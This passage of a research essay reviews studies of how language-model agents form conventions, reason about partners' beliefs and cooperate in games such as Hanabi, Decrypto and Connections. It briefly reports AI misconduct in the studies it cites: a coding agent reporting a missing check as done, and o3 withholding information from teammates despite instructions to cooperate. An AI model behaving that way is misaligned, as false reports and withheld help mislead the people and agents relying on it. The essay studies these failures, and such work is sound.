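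Training may help. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) simulates such games between a speaker model and a listener model. Both can see every earlier target, description and guess, and each picture appears once per block of rounds. As the title indicates, conventions emerge under pressure both to be understood and to keep messages short.

Players in Connections rarely get to name the same thing twice, because a blocked word is out of the game and the required letters keep changing. Guessers could still develop broader habits over a series of matches, such as using bird clues whenever possible or always writing a noun's clue for a noun, but the setter would see these habits form.

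To find out what a pair of guessers has learned, researchers could have two setters answer each clue, one that has followed all the earlier matches and one that is new. If the guessers' reveal rate rises over time only against the new setter, they are relying on habits that anyone could learn from the public record. If it also rises against the experienced setter, the guessers are either using knowledge that the record doesn't contain or becoming better than the setter at reading the record.

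### Hints that carry more than their literal meaning

Researchers can measure such habits more exactly with the card game Hanabi. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points to all the matching cards in the partner's hand. The team must play each colour in order from 1 to 5, and it loses a life for playing a card that doesn't fit.

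In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often each play should fail if hints meant only what they literally say. In one of their examples, the hints show that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. The next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. After removing the cards the player can see elsewhere, eight possible cards remain, of which one is a red 2 and two are blue 4s. The play should therefore fail five times in eight. If players fail less often than these calculations predict, the difference is their convention gap.

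The table gives results for human pairs, for people playing with three AI programs, and for pairs of rule-based programs. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
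| Pairs of rule-based programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People had an average gap of 16.4 points across the three AI partners, called Intentional, Full and Outer. Intentional chooses each hint according to what it wants the person to do. Full does the same, and also interprets the person's hints as chosen this way. Outer gives informative hints without considering how the person will read them. People took similar risks with all three partners, but those risks were much less successful with Outer. Fukushima and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the same person's games with different partners.

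Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap averages zero if the deck is properly shuffled, the partner's choices add nothing to the literal meaning of the hints, and the player uses only the record of the game. A nonzero gap is therefore good evidence that the hints conveyed more than their literal meaning. But it doesn't show that the players reasoned about each other. A simple program that always played the card its partner had just pointed to had a gap of 15.5 points, because the partner followed rules that made it point to playable cards.

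The human pairs were also not typical, because they came from a website whose users publish a system of conventions. Among 20 regular players, the gap grew by only about 0.18 points per game, and the true figure could be close to zero. Most of the 26 points probably came from conventions learned from the community rather than from getting to know a particular partner.

Fukushima and colleagues also paired language models with their own version of Full. GPT-5.4 had a gap of just 1.3 points, but 96 percent of the cards it played were certain to fit, and a player that takes no risks cannot beat the predicted failure rate. The gap is therefore almost no evidence of how it read Full's hints. GPT-5.4 mini, when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, played 56 uncertain cards and failed on 77 percent of them, compared with a predicted 72 percent, so there was no sign that it got anything extra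 from the hints.

In the other direction, Full had gaps of 12 to 38 points when it played with language models, which suggests that the models' hints carried extra information. These results come from five model set-ups with one style of prompt, in games that stopped after 30 rounds.

A similar comparison would work in Connections, although nobody can calculate the literal difficulty of a clue exactly. Researchers could give each clue to the real partner and to 20 fresh copies of the partner's model, which would have the same letters and word lists but no record of earlier play. If the real partner does better over many clues, the pair has built up some common ground during the match. Researchers should run the same comparison on the setter, since it may have learned just as much. The clue-givers also have to take some risks, because a pair that uses only dictionary definitions would show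 no gap even if the two players knew each other perfectly.

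## Testing for theory of mind

Two guessers can win at Connections through shared word associations alone if the setter misses enough of their clues, so winning is weak evidence of theory of mind. Researchers can get better evidence by asking players to predict one another's answers and then checking whether the players act on those predictions.

### Right and wrong for the wrong reasons

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement about whether language models have a theory of mind to researchers using the phrase in two ways. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people to questions about beliefs, while others mean that it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation as people. A program can pass a multiplication test by looking up products in a stored table, but it has not learned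 to multiply and will fail on any pair of numbers missing from the table.

Hu and colleagues think tests should examine the computation an agent performs. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, care about whether an agent adapts well to others, and say it makes no practical difference whether the agent explicitly models their minds. Both views support varying the players in Connections, because an agent that relies on stored associations or can't adapt should do badly with a partner whose associations are different.

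Failures can also be misleading. In one test, a model reads about a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Several models answered that Sam, who reads the label, would believe the bag held chocolate, apparently ignoring what Sam could see. But people also do worse on altered stories like this one, and a model might fail only because it didn't connect "transparent" with seeing inside. Hu and colleagues recommend controlling for every such extra demand and measuring human scores instead of assuming that people get everything right. The tests of vocabulary, spelling and rule-following in Connections are controls of this kind.

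### Predicting a move and using the prediction

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that agent. Most tests measure only the literal kind, on the assumption that anyone who can predict a move will also use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues found that this assumption fails badly for some language models, though it is reasonable for people.

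Researchers had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays Rock, perfect play is always Paper, and random play scores on average 1 point per round less. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated how far below perfect play it would have scored by playing the best reply to each prediction.

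| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that counts past moves | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted its opponent's moves but made little use of the predictions when choosing its own. Adding the prediction to the prompt before the model moved did not fully fix this. Even when the prompt included the opponent's actual next move, Llama 3 70B lost 0.24 points per round, three times as many as the counting program.

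By contrast, the distilled DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted poorly, so a test of prediction alone would have underrated it.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers ask for the prediction. Mixtral correctly predicted 97 percent of moves when they read its answer directly from its next-word probabilities, 60 percent when it had to answer a question, and 34 percent when it had to reason step by step first. With three possible moves, 34 percent is no better than chance. A poor prediction may therefore reflect the question format more than the model's understanding of the other player.

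These models are old, and newer ones predict beliefs much better. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun of a set of belief questions from 2023. A model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every version of the question correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, compared with 87.5 for people.

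The evidence on acting is more mixed. *EnactToM* (2026) gives agents household tasks in which each agent has private information and limited chances to communicate. On the hard tasks, seven frontier models correctly answered an average of 45 percent of questions about beliefs, but none completed any task in all three attempts. The gap is partly due to the scoring, since succeeding three times in a row is much harder than answering one question.

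In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used a persuasion task in which players first had to find out what their listener knew and wanted. People did 11 percent better than OpenAI's o1-preview. When the researchers supplied the listener's preferences, o1-preview did better than people, so its weakness was probably finding out about the listener, not planning. But in a later study by the participant-recruitment company Prolific and academic and industry partners, agents had to make others believe particular things through actions instead of conversation, and GPT-5 outperformed the human group, so a general claim that models can predict but not act would be out of date.

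### One turn of Decrypto

Of the games that have been tested, Decrypto is the most similar to Connections. Lupu and colleagues call the clue-giver Alice, the partner Bob and the opponent Eve. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve never sees, such as star (1), jazz (2), thunder (3) and plane (4).

1. Alice receives a secret code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4.
2. She gives one public hint for each digit, in order. For this code, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
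3. Bob and Eve each guess the code without seeing the other's guess.
4. The game reveals the code and both guesses. A wrong guess by Bob counts as a miscommunication, and a right guess by Eve counts as an interception.

Eve wins after two miscommunications or two interceptions. Alice and Bob win if they get through eight turns. In the first turn, Eve has no earlier hints to help her choose among the 24 possible codes, but afterwards she knows which digit each old hint stood for. If "Zeus" and "lightning" both stood for 3, she will recognize that the next hint about storms also stands for 3.

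Alice therefore needs hints that fit the keywords but not the earlier hints. Lupu and colleagues give the example of "two", "clone" and "AC/DC" for the code 4-1-3. A plane in geometry has two dimensions, programmers can "clone" or "star" a project on GitHub, and AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". If Eve remembered "bass" as a hint for digit 2, she might well assign "AC/DC" to that digit too. The hints were meant for readers of a machine-learning paper and would probably fail if Bob knew nothing about programming.

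The rational speech act model with an eavesdropper implies that Bob should think about Eve too. If two codes fit the hints equally well, he should prefer the one that Eve is less likely to guess, because Alice would have tried to avoid hints that revealed her code to Eve.

### Word lists that beat language models

Ideal play requires reasoning about beliefs, but the strongest teams in Decrypto, the word-embedding programs mentioned earlier, did none. For each digit, the program playing Alice finds the nouns closest to that digit's keyword, discards any that are closer to another keyword, and picks one of the rest at random. The program playing Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword. If both use the same embedding, Bob is always right.

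When Alice chose from the 16 closest nouns, the GloVe and Word2Vec programs played well with copies of themselves and with each other, and did better than every team of language models. They did poorly when a language model replaced either player. Two GloVe programs had no information about each other, but a researcher who saw only their winning record might conclude that they understood each other very well.

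Language models did about as well with other models as with copies of themselves, and their success depended mostly on which model played Bob. Two copies of the same model did not always make the same associations. In one game, Llama 3.1 8B gave the hint "biology" for "cell", and its copy matched the hint to "mother".

Most language-model teams lost to Eve, usually because their hints were too obvious. With the keyword "horse", Llama 3.1 8B used "steed", "charger" and "mount", then "beast". Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with two Llama models and found that model size affected the results more than wording, so the prompt was probably not the cause of the losses.

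### Ten games with human hints

To see how well models understand people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which people played Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with the same human hints and the same guesses by Eve, but with a program or a model as Bob. The table gives averages over three runs. A game ends after two miscommunications, so the maximum across the ten games is twenty.

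| Bob | Miscommunications | Games won | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (original games) | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0% | 3.0 |
| GloVe program | 20 | 0% | 3.1 |
| Word2Vec program | 20 | 0% | 2.7 |

The embedding programs had beaten every language-model team when they played each other, but they won no games with human hints. This is the clearest evidence in the study that success with one partner may not predict success with another.

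The gap between people and Claude is less certain. People won four of ten games, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 17 to 69 percent, and Claude had only slightly more miscommunications than people did. The replay also favoured people, because Alice could adjust her later hints to her human partner's mistakes but not to a model's.

Models were better at eavesdropping on people than at understanding them as partners. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced Eve, it made 15 interceptions and the human teams' win rate fell to 20 percent. If the same is true in Connections, a model playing setter will be harder for human guessers to beat than you would expect from its record as their partner.

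Lupu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to answer questions about characters' beliefs in stories. This training did not help it in the game. It won no games as Bob and lasted 2.5 turns on average, compared with 3.0 for the original model.

### Three questions about beliefs

Lupu and colleagues then interrupted games between models to ask about beliefs. Two of their tests come from an experiment in which children open a Smarties box and find pencils. The children say what they thought was in the box before it was opened, and what another child would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both. In Decrypto, the hidden keywords play the part of the pencils, and Eve gets three separate prompts:

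- The first asks her to guess the four keywords.
- The second tells her the keywords and asks what she thought they were beforehand. This tests representational change, the ability to recognise that one's own belief has changed.
- The third also tells her the keywords, but asks what a second interceptor who had not seen them would think they were. This tests false belief, the ability to recognise that someone else is wrong.

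The researchers used only turns on which Eve's original guess was wrong. She passed the weak version of either test if she gave any answer except the true keywords, and the strong version only if she repeated her original guess. Most models did well on the weak versions, but none passed a strong version more than 10 percent of the time.

The scores on the strong version look worse than they are. Because the prompts were separate, Eve could not see her original guess when she answered the later questions. A person would remember the guess, but the model had to work out what it would have said. In the false-belief test, there is also no reason to expect a second interceptor to guess the same four words. The weak version, however, is too easy, since a model can pass with four random words. Neither version measures the wide range of ability between them.

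The third test, perspective taking, is more useful for Connections. After Alice had given her hints, the researchers asked her to predict Eve's guess. All the models except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so about 52 percent of the time.

The mistake is easiest to see on the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random. The keywords in one game were "hill", "library", "material" and "marriage", and the hints were "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric". Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly listed the four keywords among the things Eve knew. OpenAI's o1 also predicted that Eve would guess the right code, even when the prompt stressed that she did not know the keywords. Llama 3.1 70B recognised that Eve's guess would probably be random. Lupu and colleagues suggest that newer models may do worse because their training on problems with checkable solutions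 rewards them for always giving a definite answer.

They call this a double failure, because a player who expects an interception should choose different hints. But Alice made her prediction after she had given the hints. She may not have considered Eve until she was asked, or she may have considered her and ignored the conclusion. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask for the prediction before Alice gives her hints.

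Lupu and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 with the same conclusion about reasoning models, and compared the gaps to those of children under five. The newest models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. Several generations have followed, and current models may no longer give Eve the keywords, but the test is cheap enough to repeat with each new model.

### Interpreting a hint and predicting its interpretation

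In *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), five agents played the card game Hanabi. During play, the agent giving each hint wrote down its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint, and the recipient wrote down its actual interpretation. After the game, another language model compared the three statements.

The first-order score measures how well the interpretation matched the reason, and the second-order score measures how well the prediction matched the interpretation. All 14 models had a higher first-order score. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 84 out of 100 for interpreting hints and 72 for predicting interpretations.

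Models with higher scores also tended to play better. The correlation with the game score was 0.76 for first-order scores and 0.58 for second-order scores. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. Fourteen models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95 percent intervals run from about 0.38 to 0.92 for first-order scores and from 0.07 to 0.85 for second-order scores, so the second-order correlation could be the stronger one.

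A correlation across models also can't separate theory of mind from general ability, because a stronger model is likely to do better at everything. The connection between belief scores and game scores is loose. For example, Llama 3.3 70B beat Qwen3 30B on both belief scores (82 to 73 and 70 to 54) but averaged 7 in the game, compared with 20 for Qwen3.

Those game scores are evidently on a scale of 100, because some are as high as 40, above Hanabi's maximum of 25, and every reported minimum and maximum is a multiple of four. The best average, 30 for DeepSeek-R1, would then equal seven or eight cards out of 25. None of these models played well, so the results provide little evidence about what distinguishes good players.

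### Telling strangers too much

In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) studied The Chameleon, a party game in which the players don't know who the opponent is, unlike the clue-giver in Connections. All the players see a list of words, and all but one, the chameleon, know which word is the secret. Each player says a related word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If the vote is right, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word.

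A clear clue proves that a player knows the secret, but it also helps the chameleon guess it. Karabag and colleagues ran games with four players and 16 possible secrets. GPT-5 was always the chameleon, and copies of one model played the other three roles.

| Model playing the other three | Caught the chameleon | Chameleon then guessed the secret | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
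| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

GPT-5's team was the best at catching the chameleon and won nothing, because its clues had always given the secret away.

A simple strategy would have done much better. If the three players agree in advance to say the same word whatever the secret is, the chameleon can copy them, and the players vote for it one time in four. It then has to guess the secret from 16 words with no information, and is wrong 15 times in 16. The three players therefore win 1/4 × 15/16 of games, or 23 percent.

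This strategy requires no thought about anyone's beliefs, so beating the models' scores isn't evidence of theory of mind. The models' low scores are better evidence that they lacked something, although they weren't allowed to agree on a strategy. The models may not have considered what the chameleon would learn from their clues, or they may have worried too much about looking suspicious. A clue-giver in Connections doesn't need to look innocent, so if it also gives clues that are too obvious, worry about looking suspicious can't be the explanation.

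### Asking for predictions in Connections

Researchers could adapt the perspective-taking test to Connections by asking the clue-giver, before it sends a clue, how likely the partner and the setter each are to name the target word. They would then compare these forecasts with the listeners' answers, including the partner's answers to blocked clues.

In this invented example, the letters C-A are showing. The partner knows more about medicine and music, and the setter knows more about food.

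| Target word | Forecast for partner | Forecast for setter | Partner right? | Setter right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| catalyst | 90% | 90% | yes | yes |
| catheter | 80% | 20% | yes | no |
| cashew | 70% | 60% | no | yes |
| cadenza | 60% | 10% | yes | no |

The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The squared difference is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for "catheter" and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 for "cashew". The average over all eight forecasts is 0.115. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

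A clue-giver may score well just by predicting which clues are easy. To test whether it can also tell the listeners apart, researchers can replace each pair of forecasts with their average, so that "catheter" gets 50 percent for both players. The score then worsens from 0.115 to 0.20. The difference comes from telling the listeners apart, and it would be zero for a clue-giver that made the same forecast for both.

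The two listeners should be about equally good overall. Otherwise, the clue-giver could improve its forecasts just by favoring the one that is better at word puzzles. The listeners must also be different models from the clue-giver. If all three are copies of one model, the clue-giver can forecast the listeners' answers from what it would answer itself, which is the empathy that Premack and Woodruff wanted to rule out in their chimpanzee. Researchers can also have a fresh copy of the clue-giver answer each clue and use its hit rate as the forecast for both listeners. The clue-giver's own forecasts should be more accurate than these.

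Four clues are enough to illustrate the calculation, but a real test would need many games. Researchers should also ask the question in more than one format, because the format changed Mixtral's predictions so much.

### Checking whether the forecast changes the clue

To test whether the clue-giver uses its forecasts, the program can ask it for several clues to the same target word and a forecast for each, then let it choose which clue to send. The researchers then give all the clues to fresh copies of both listeners to measure how well each clue would have worked. The forecast chance of a reveal is the forecast chance that the partner succeeds multiplied by the chance that the setter fails.

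| Clue to "catheter" (invented numbers) | Forecast for partner | Forecast for setter | Forecast chance of a reveal | Measured chance of a reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube that a nurse inserts | 90% | 80% | 18% | 27% |
| Frederic Foley's invention | 70% | 20% | 56% | 54% |
| Hollow medical item | 30% | 30% | 21% | 16% |

The clue about Foley is the best by either measure. If the clue-giver sends the one about the nurse, it gives up 27 percentage points even though it correctly forecast that the Foley clue would do better. Llama 2 failed in the same way in Rock, Paper, Scissors. If the clue-giver had wrongly forecast that the nurse clue would do best and then sent it, it would have given up the same 27 points, but because of a bad forecast.

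A clue-giver that sends the best clue may not have used its forecasts to choose it. It might have settled on the Foley clue first and then produced numbers to match. Researchers can test this by copying the game at the point of choice and swapping the two columns of forecasts, so that the setter appears to be the one with medical knowledge. The forecast chances of a reveal become 8 percent for the nurse clue, 6 percent for the Foley clue and 21 percent for the vague clue about a hollow item. A clue-giver that uses the forecasts should switch to the vague clue, while one that had already settled on the Foley clue will send it again.

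In another copy, the program can give the clue-giver the measured hit rates instead. If the clue-giver then chooses much better, its main problem was predicting the listeners. If it still chooses badly, it has trouble using the information it has.

### Does asking change the play?

One objection is that a model may think about the setter only because someone has asked it to, so the match would measure how well it plays with a reminder. Earlier work cited by Riemer and colleagues offers some evidence for this. In a simple coordination game, GPT-4 learned to take turns with its partner only when the prompt made it predict the partner's move first.

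The effect is often small, though. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B play Decrypto 1,000 times in each role. Telling it to reason about its partner's observations, goals and likely next actions raised its win rate from 10.4 to 12.8 percent as Bob, a difference that could be chance, and from 87.4 to 88.2 percent as Eve. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, the same instruction raised the average score from 94.7 to 96.4. Showing the model its partner's actual intention and next action raised the score to 117.7, so accurate information about the partner helped, but the instruction produced little of it.

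Sivakumaran and colleagues got better results by training the model to predict its partner's reasoning as a short series of internal number vectors rather than in words, and then to act with those vectors in its context. This raised its win rate as Bob to 14.8 percent and its Overcooked score to 106.7. Training it to write out the partner's reasoning helped less. If that holds for other models, a written prediction may miss some of what a player has worked out about its partner.

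Lupu and colleagues avoided the problem by deleting their questions and the answers from the record before the next turn. The same method would work in Connections if the forecast were collected in a separate copy of the game. But the forecast could not then influence the clue, so this method can test how well the clue-giver predicts but not whether it uses its predictions.

Researchers therefore need to run some games without any questions and compare the reveal rates. They also need to control for the extra thinking that a question causes. The prompts in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), a study of a game in which two players each choose a word, suggest how. One is for the choice alone, another adds step-by-step thinking, and a third adds thinking about what the other player will do, given what each knows about the other. In Connections, the equivalent of the step-by-step prompt could have the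 clue-giver rate how common each target word is, which takes about as long as a forecast but doesn't involve the listeners.

If forecasting raises the reveal rate and rating words does not, the model can reason about its listeners but seldom does so unprompted. A developer could add the forecasting question to every turn, but the unprompted score would still better predict the model's behavior in settings without that question.

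## What the scores say about cooperation between AI systems

Developers increasingly run language models in teams, so it is tempting to treat a good score at Connections as a sign that the agents would work well together on other tasks. Parikh and Ghosal encourage this when they call the game a good benchmark for social intelligence, though they do not spell out the argument. It needs three premises:

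1. The score measures how well the guessers coordinate.
2. Coordinating in the game takes the same abilities as other joint work.
3. Agents that have those abilities will cooperate.

### Does the score measure coordination?

The score does measure coordination if coordination just means making matching choices, as when Schelling's couple go to the same floor. Every reveal is then an example, because two players named the same word without agreeing on it first. But this definition makes it harder to argue that the score matters for other work. The word-embedding programs in Decrypto also coordinated with each other in this sense, yet they won none of the games with human hints.

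Scores can also depend on errors that have nothing to do with judging a partner. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a tournament in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. In its version of Codenames, an illegal clue ended the game at once, which happened in 38.6 percent of final-stage games. An agent from the team In2AI played 69 of these games, and other players' illegal clues ended 34 of them. The organisers concluded that the Codenames ranking mixed skill with rule-following. This is less of a problem in Connections if the program cancels an illegal clue and continues the game.

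Scores are much stronger evidence of cooperation when researchers control for vocabulary and spelling and have the partner and setter swap roles. If the clues still favour whichever listener is currently the partner, the clue-giver is tailoring them to that listener, a skill that could be useful outside the game.

### Does other work need the same abilities?

Software development is a good comparison because tests can show whether the code works. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could exchange messages at any time. A pair succeeded if its merged code passed the tests for both features.

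Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and grouped them by cause.

| Cause of failure | Share | Example | Does Connections test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist | Partly: the clue-giver has to predict a guess, but not keep track of a partner's unfinished work |
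| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and reported it done, but the check was missing | No: guessers make no promises |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer | Partly: partners have to understand clues, but cannot discuss them |

Agents that could message each other made fewer conflicting edits but did not succeed significantly more often. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

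The best evidence that practice at one cooperative game helps with another comes from Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They trained a small Qwen3 model on Hanabi games with a rating for every possible move. Its score on a separate test of cooperative guessing in groups rose by 11 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two scores, because they changed the model and measured the effect.

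But the model also gained 6.4 points on a test of reasoning about the order of events and got slightly better at following instructions, while its maths score stayed about the same. It may have learned more about keeping track of a long record than about partners. Training another copy for the same length of time on a single-player puzzle would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does rank in one game predict rank in another?

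The MindGames tournament allows a rough comparison. Five agents built on small open-weight models qualified in Codenames, Colonel Blotto and a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 troops among three battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players talk and then privately choose whether to cooperate with each opponent. The table gives each agent's skill rating, with its rank among the five in brackets.

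| Team | Codenames | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 28.2 (1) | 29.8 (3) | 19.3 (4) |
| Corleone | 26.7 (2) | 17.4 (4) | 29.0 (2) |
| In2AI | 26.6 (3) | 36.8 (1) | 39.3 (1) |
| Odyssean | 25.5 (4) | 5.5 (5) | 18.9 (5) |
| STARS | 23.5 (5) | 31.8 (2) | 25.1 (3) |

In these ratings, an agent's rank in Codenames was almost unrelated to its rank in Colonel Blotto or the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rank correlations were −0.1 and 0.1, respectively, where 1 means that the agents rank in the same order in both games and about 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation between Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.7.

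Five agents are far too few to settle the question, though, since even a correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The Codenames ratings are also very close together, and each is uncertain by 1.5 to 2 points. Odyssean came last at Colonel Blotto because it forfeited 77 of its 79 games with illegal moves, so its rank is weak evidence of how well it judged its opponents.

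If a larger study found a correlation, general ability could explain it. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compared eight models and found that those that scored higher on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, also tended to do better at maths and coding. Sokoban has only one player, so cooperation cannot explain that pattern.

Familiarity with a game might matter too. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) paired different models in eleven environments and tested what they already knew about those environments. Scores at the same game can also vary greatly between studies. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6 out of 25 at two-player Hanabi in an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt.

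Nobody seems to have compared models' scores at Connections, or a similar word game, with how well they work in software or office teams. A useful study would measure each model's word-game score and its success at the same coding tasks when working alone and in a pair. If the game measures something about working together, models with higher game scores should do better in pairs than lower-scoring models that do equally well alone. Matching the models on solo success is important because a model that solves few tasks alone can't solve many fewer in a pair.

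### Is success in the game at least necessary?

A more modest argument is that success at the game is necessary for wider coordination but not sufficient. Two agents that can't agree on one word, with fixed rules and nothing else to do, seem unlikely to manage a large program together. Success isn't sufficient because real work also involves promises, changing plans and conflicts of interest.

Success in these games probably isn't necessary for cooperation. A physicist who is bad at Pictionary can still write papers with other physicists because, unlike guessers in Connections, colleagues can usually define their terms, ask questions and show each other their work. Open planning may also help. In CooperBench, agents' edits clashed 29 percent of the time when there was a plan in the first turn and 52 percent of the time when there wasn't.

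The similarity between setter and partner probably held back GPT-4o's guessers, but it would not stop two copies of GPT-4o from dividing up a report. Developers can also reduce the need for coordination by assigning each agent a role and checking the results.

A better minimum requirement would be the same game without a setter, where guessers could give clues as plain as they liked. Agents that failed this would have a more basic problem with vocabulary, rules or communication.

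### Able to help, but willing?

All the guessers in Connections benefit when they earn a letter, so none of them can gain by misleading a partner, leaving the work to others or changing sides. The same is true of Cat and Dog, the game Hayler and colleagues studied, because its players share one score. A good result in either game is evidence that agents can cooperate, but not that they would if they could gain by refusing.

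In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether willingness to cooperate still matters when a developer gives the whole team one goal. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information, and each task required four pieces. Agents could request pieces from one another, and an agent lost nothing by sending one because it kept a copy. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting its tasks promptly.

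To separate ability from willingness, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The agents mainly had to answer requests when software made them, but had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks when software did the answering. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
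|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the task, since it reached 95 percent when it could count on getting answers. But about 39 percent of its private notes mentioned withholding information or bargaining with it, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of the reward for a task, almost tripled o3's output.

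Some of the shortfall may have had causes other than unwillingness. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests, but it completed far fewer tasks when software made the requests, possibly because there were so many of them. Telling o3 agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit promptly raised their output by 83 percent without any bonus, so part of their problem may have been working out what the group's goal required. Still, the results are good evidence that, at least in these older models, ability and a shared goal do not guarantee that agents will help each other.

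### When interests conflict

Agents that work for different people often have some shared and some conflicting interests, which researchers call mixed motives. In one version of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

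Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a dilemma of this kind and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. They collected ten answers from each model at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity but went back to defecting at higher levels.

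They explain the switch with a formal model in which similar players tend to change their moves together. Let *b* be the probability that if one player switches from defecting to cooperating, the other does too. With the payoffs above, a player who switches gets 2 points with probability *b* and 0 otherwise, which averages 2*b*. Continuing to defect earns 1 point, so switching earns more on average if *b* is more than one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one player's switch need not cause the other's.

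In their written reasoning, the models mostly considered their own payoffs and rarely the total for both players. Some also cooperated for poor reasons. In a later test with five models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that a similarity score based on random coin tosses or die rolls was meaningless, and both still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. The Gemini and Claude models treated such scores much like meaningful ones.

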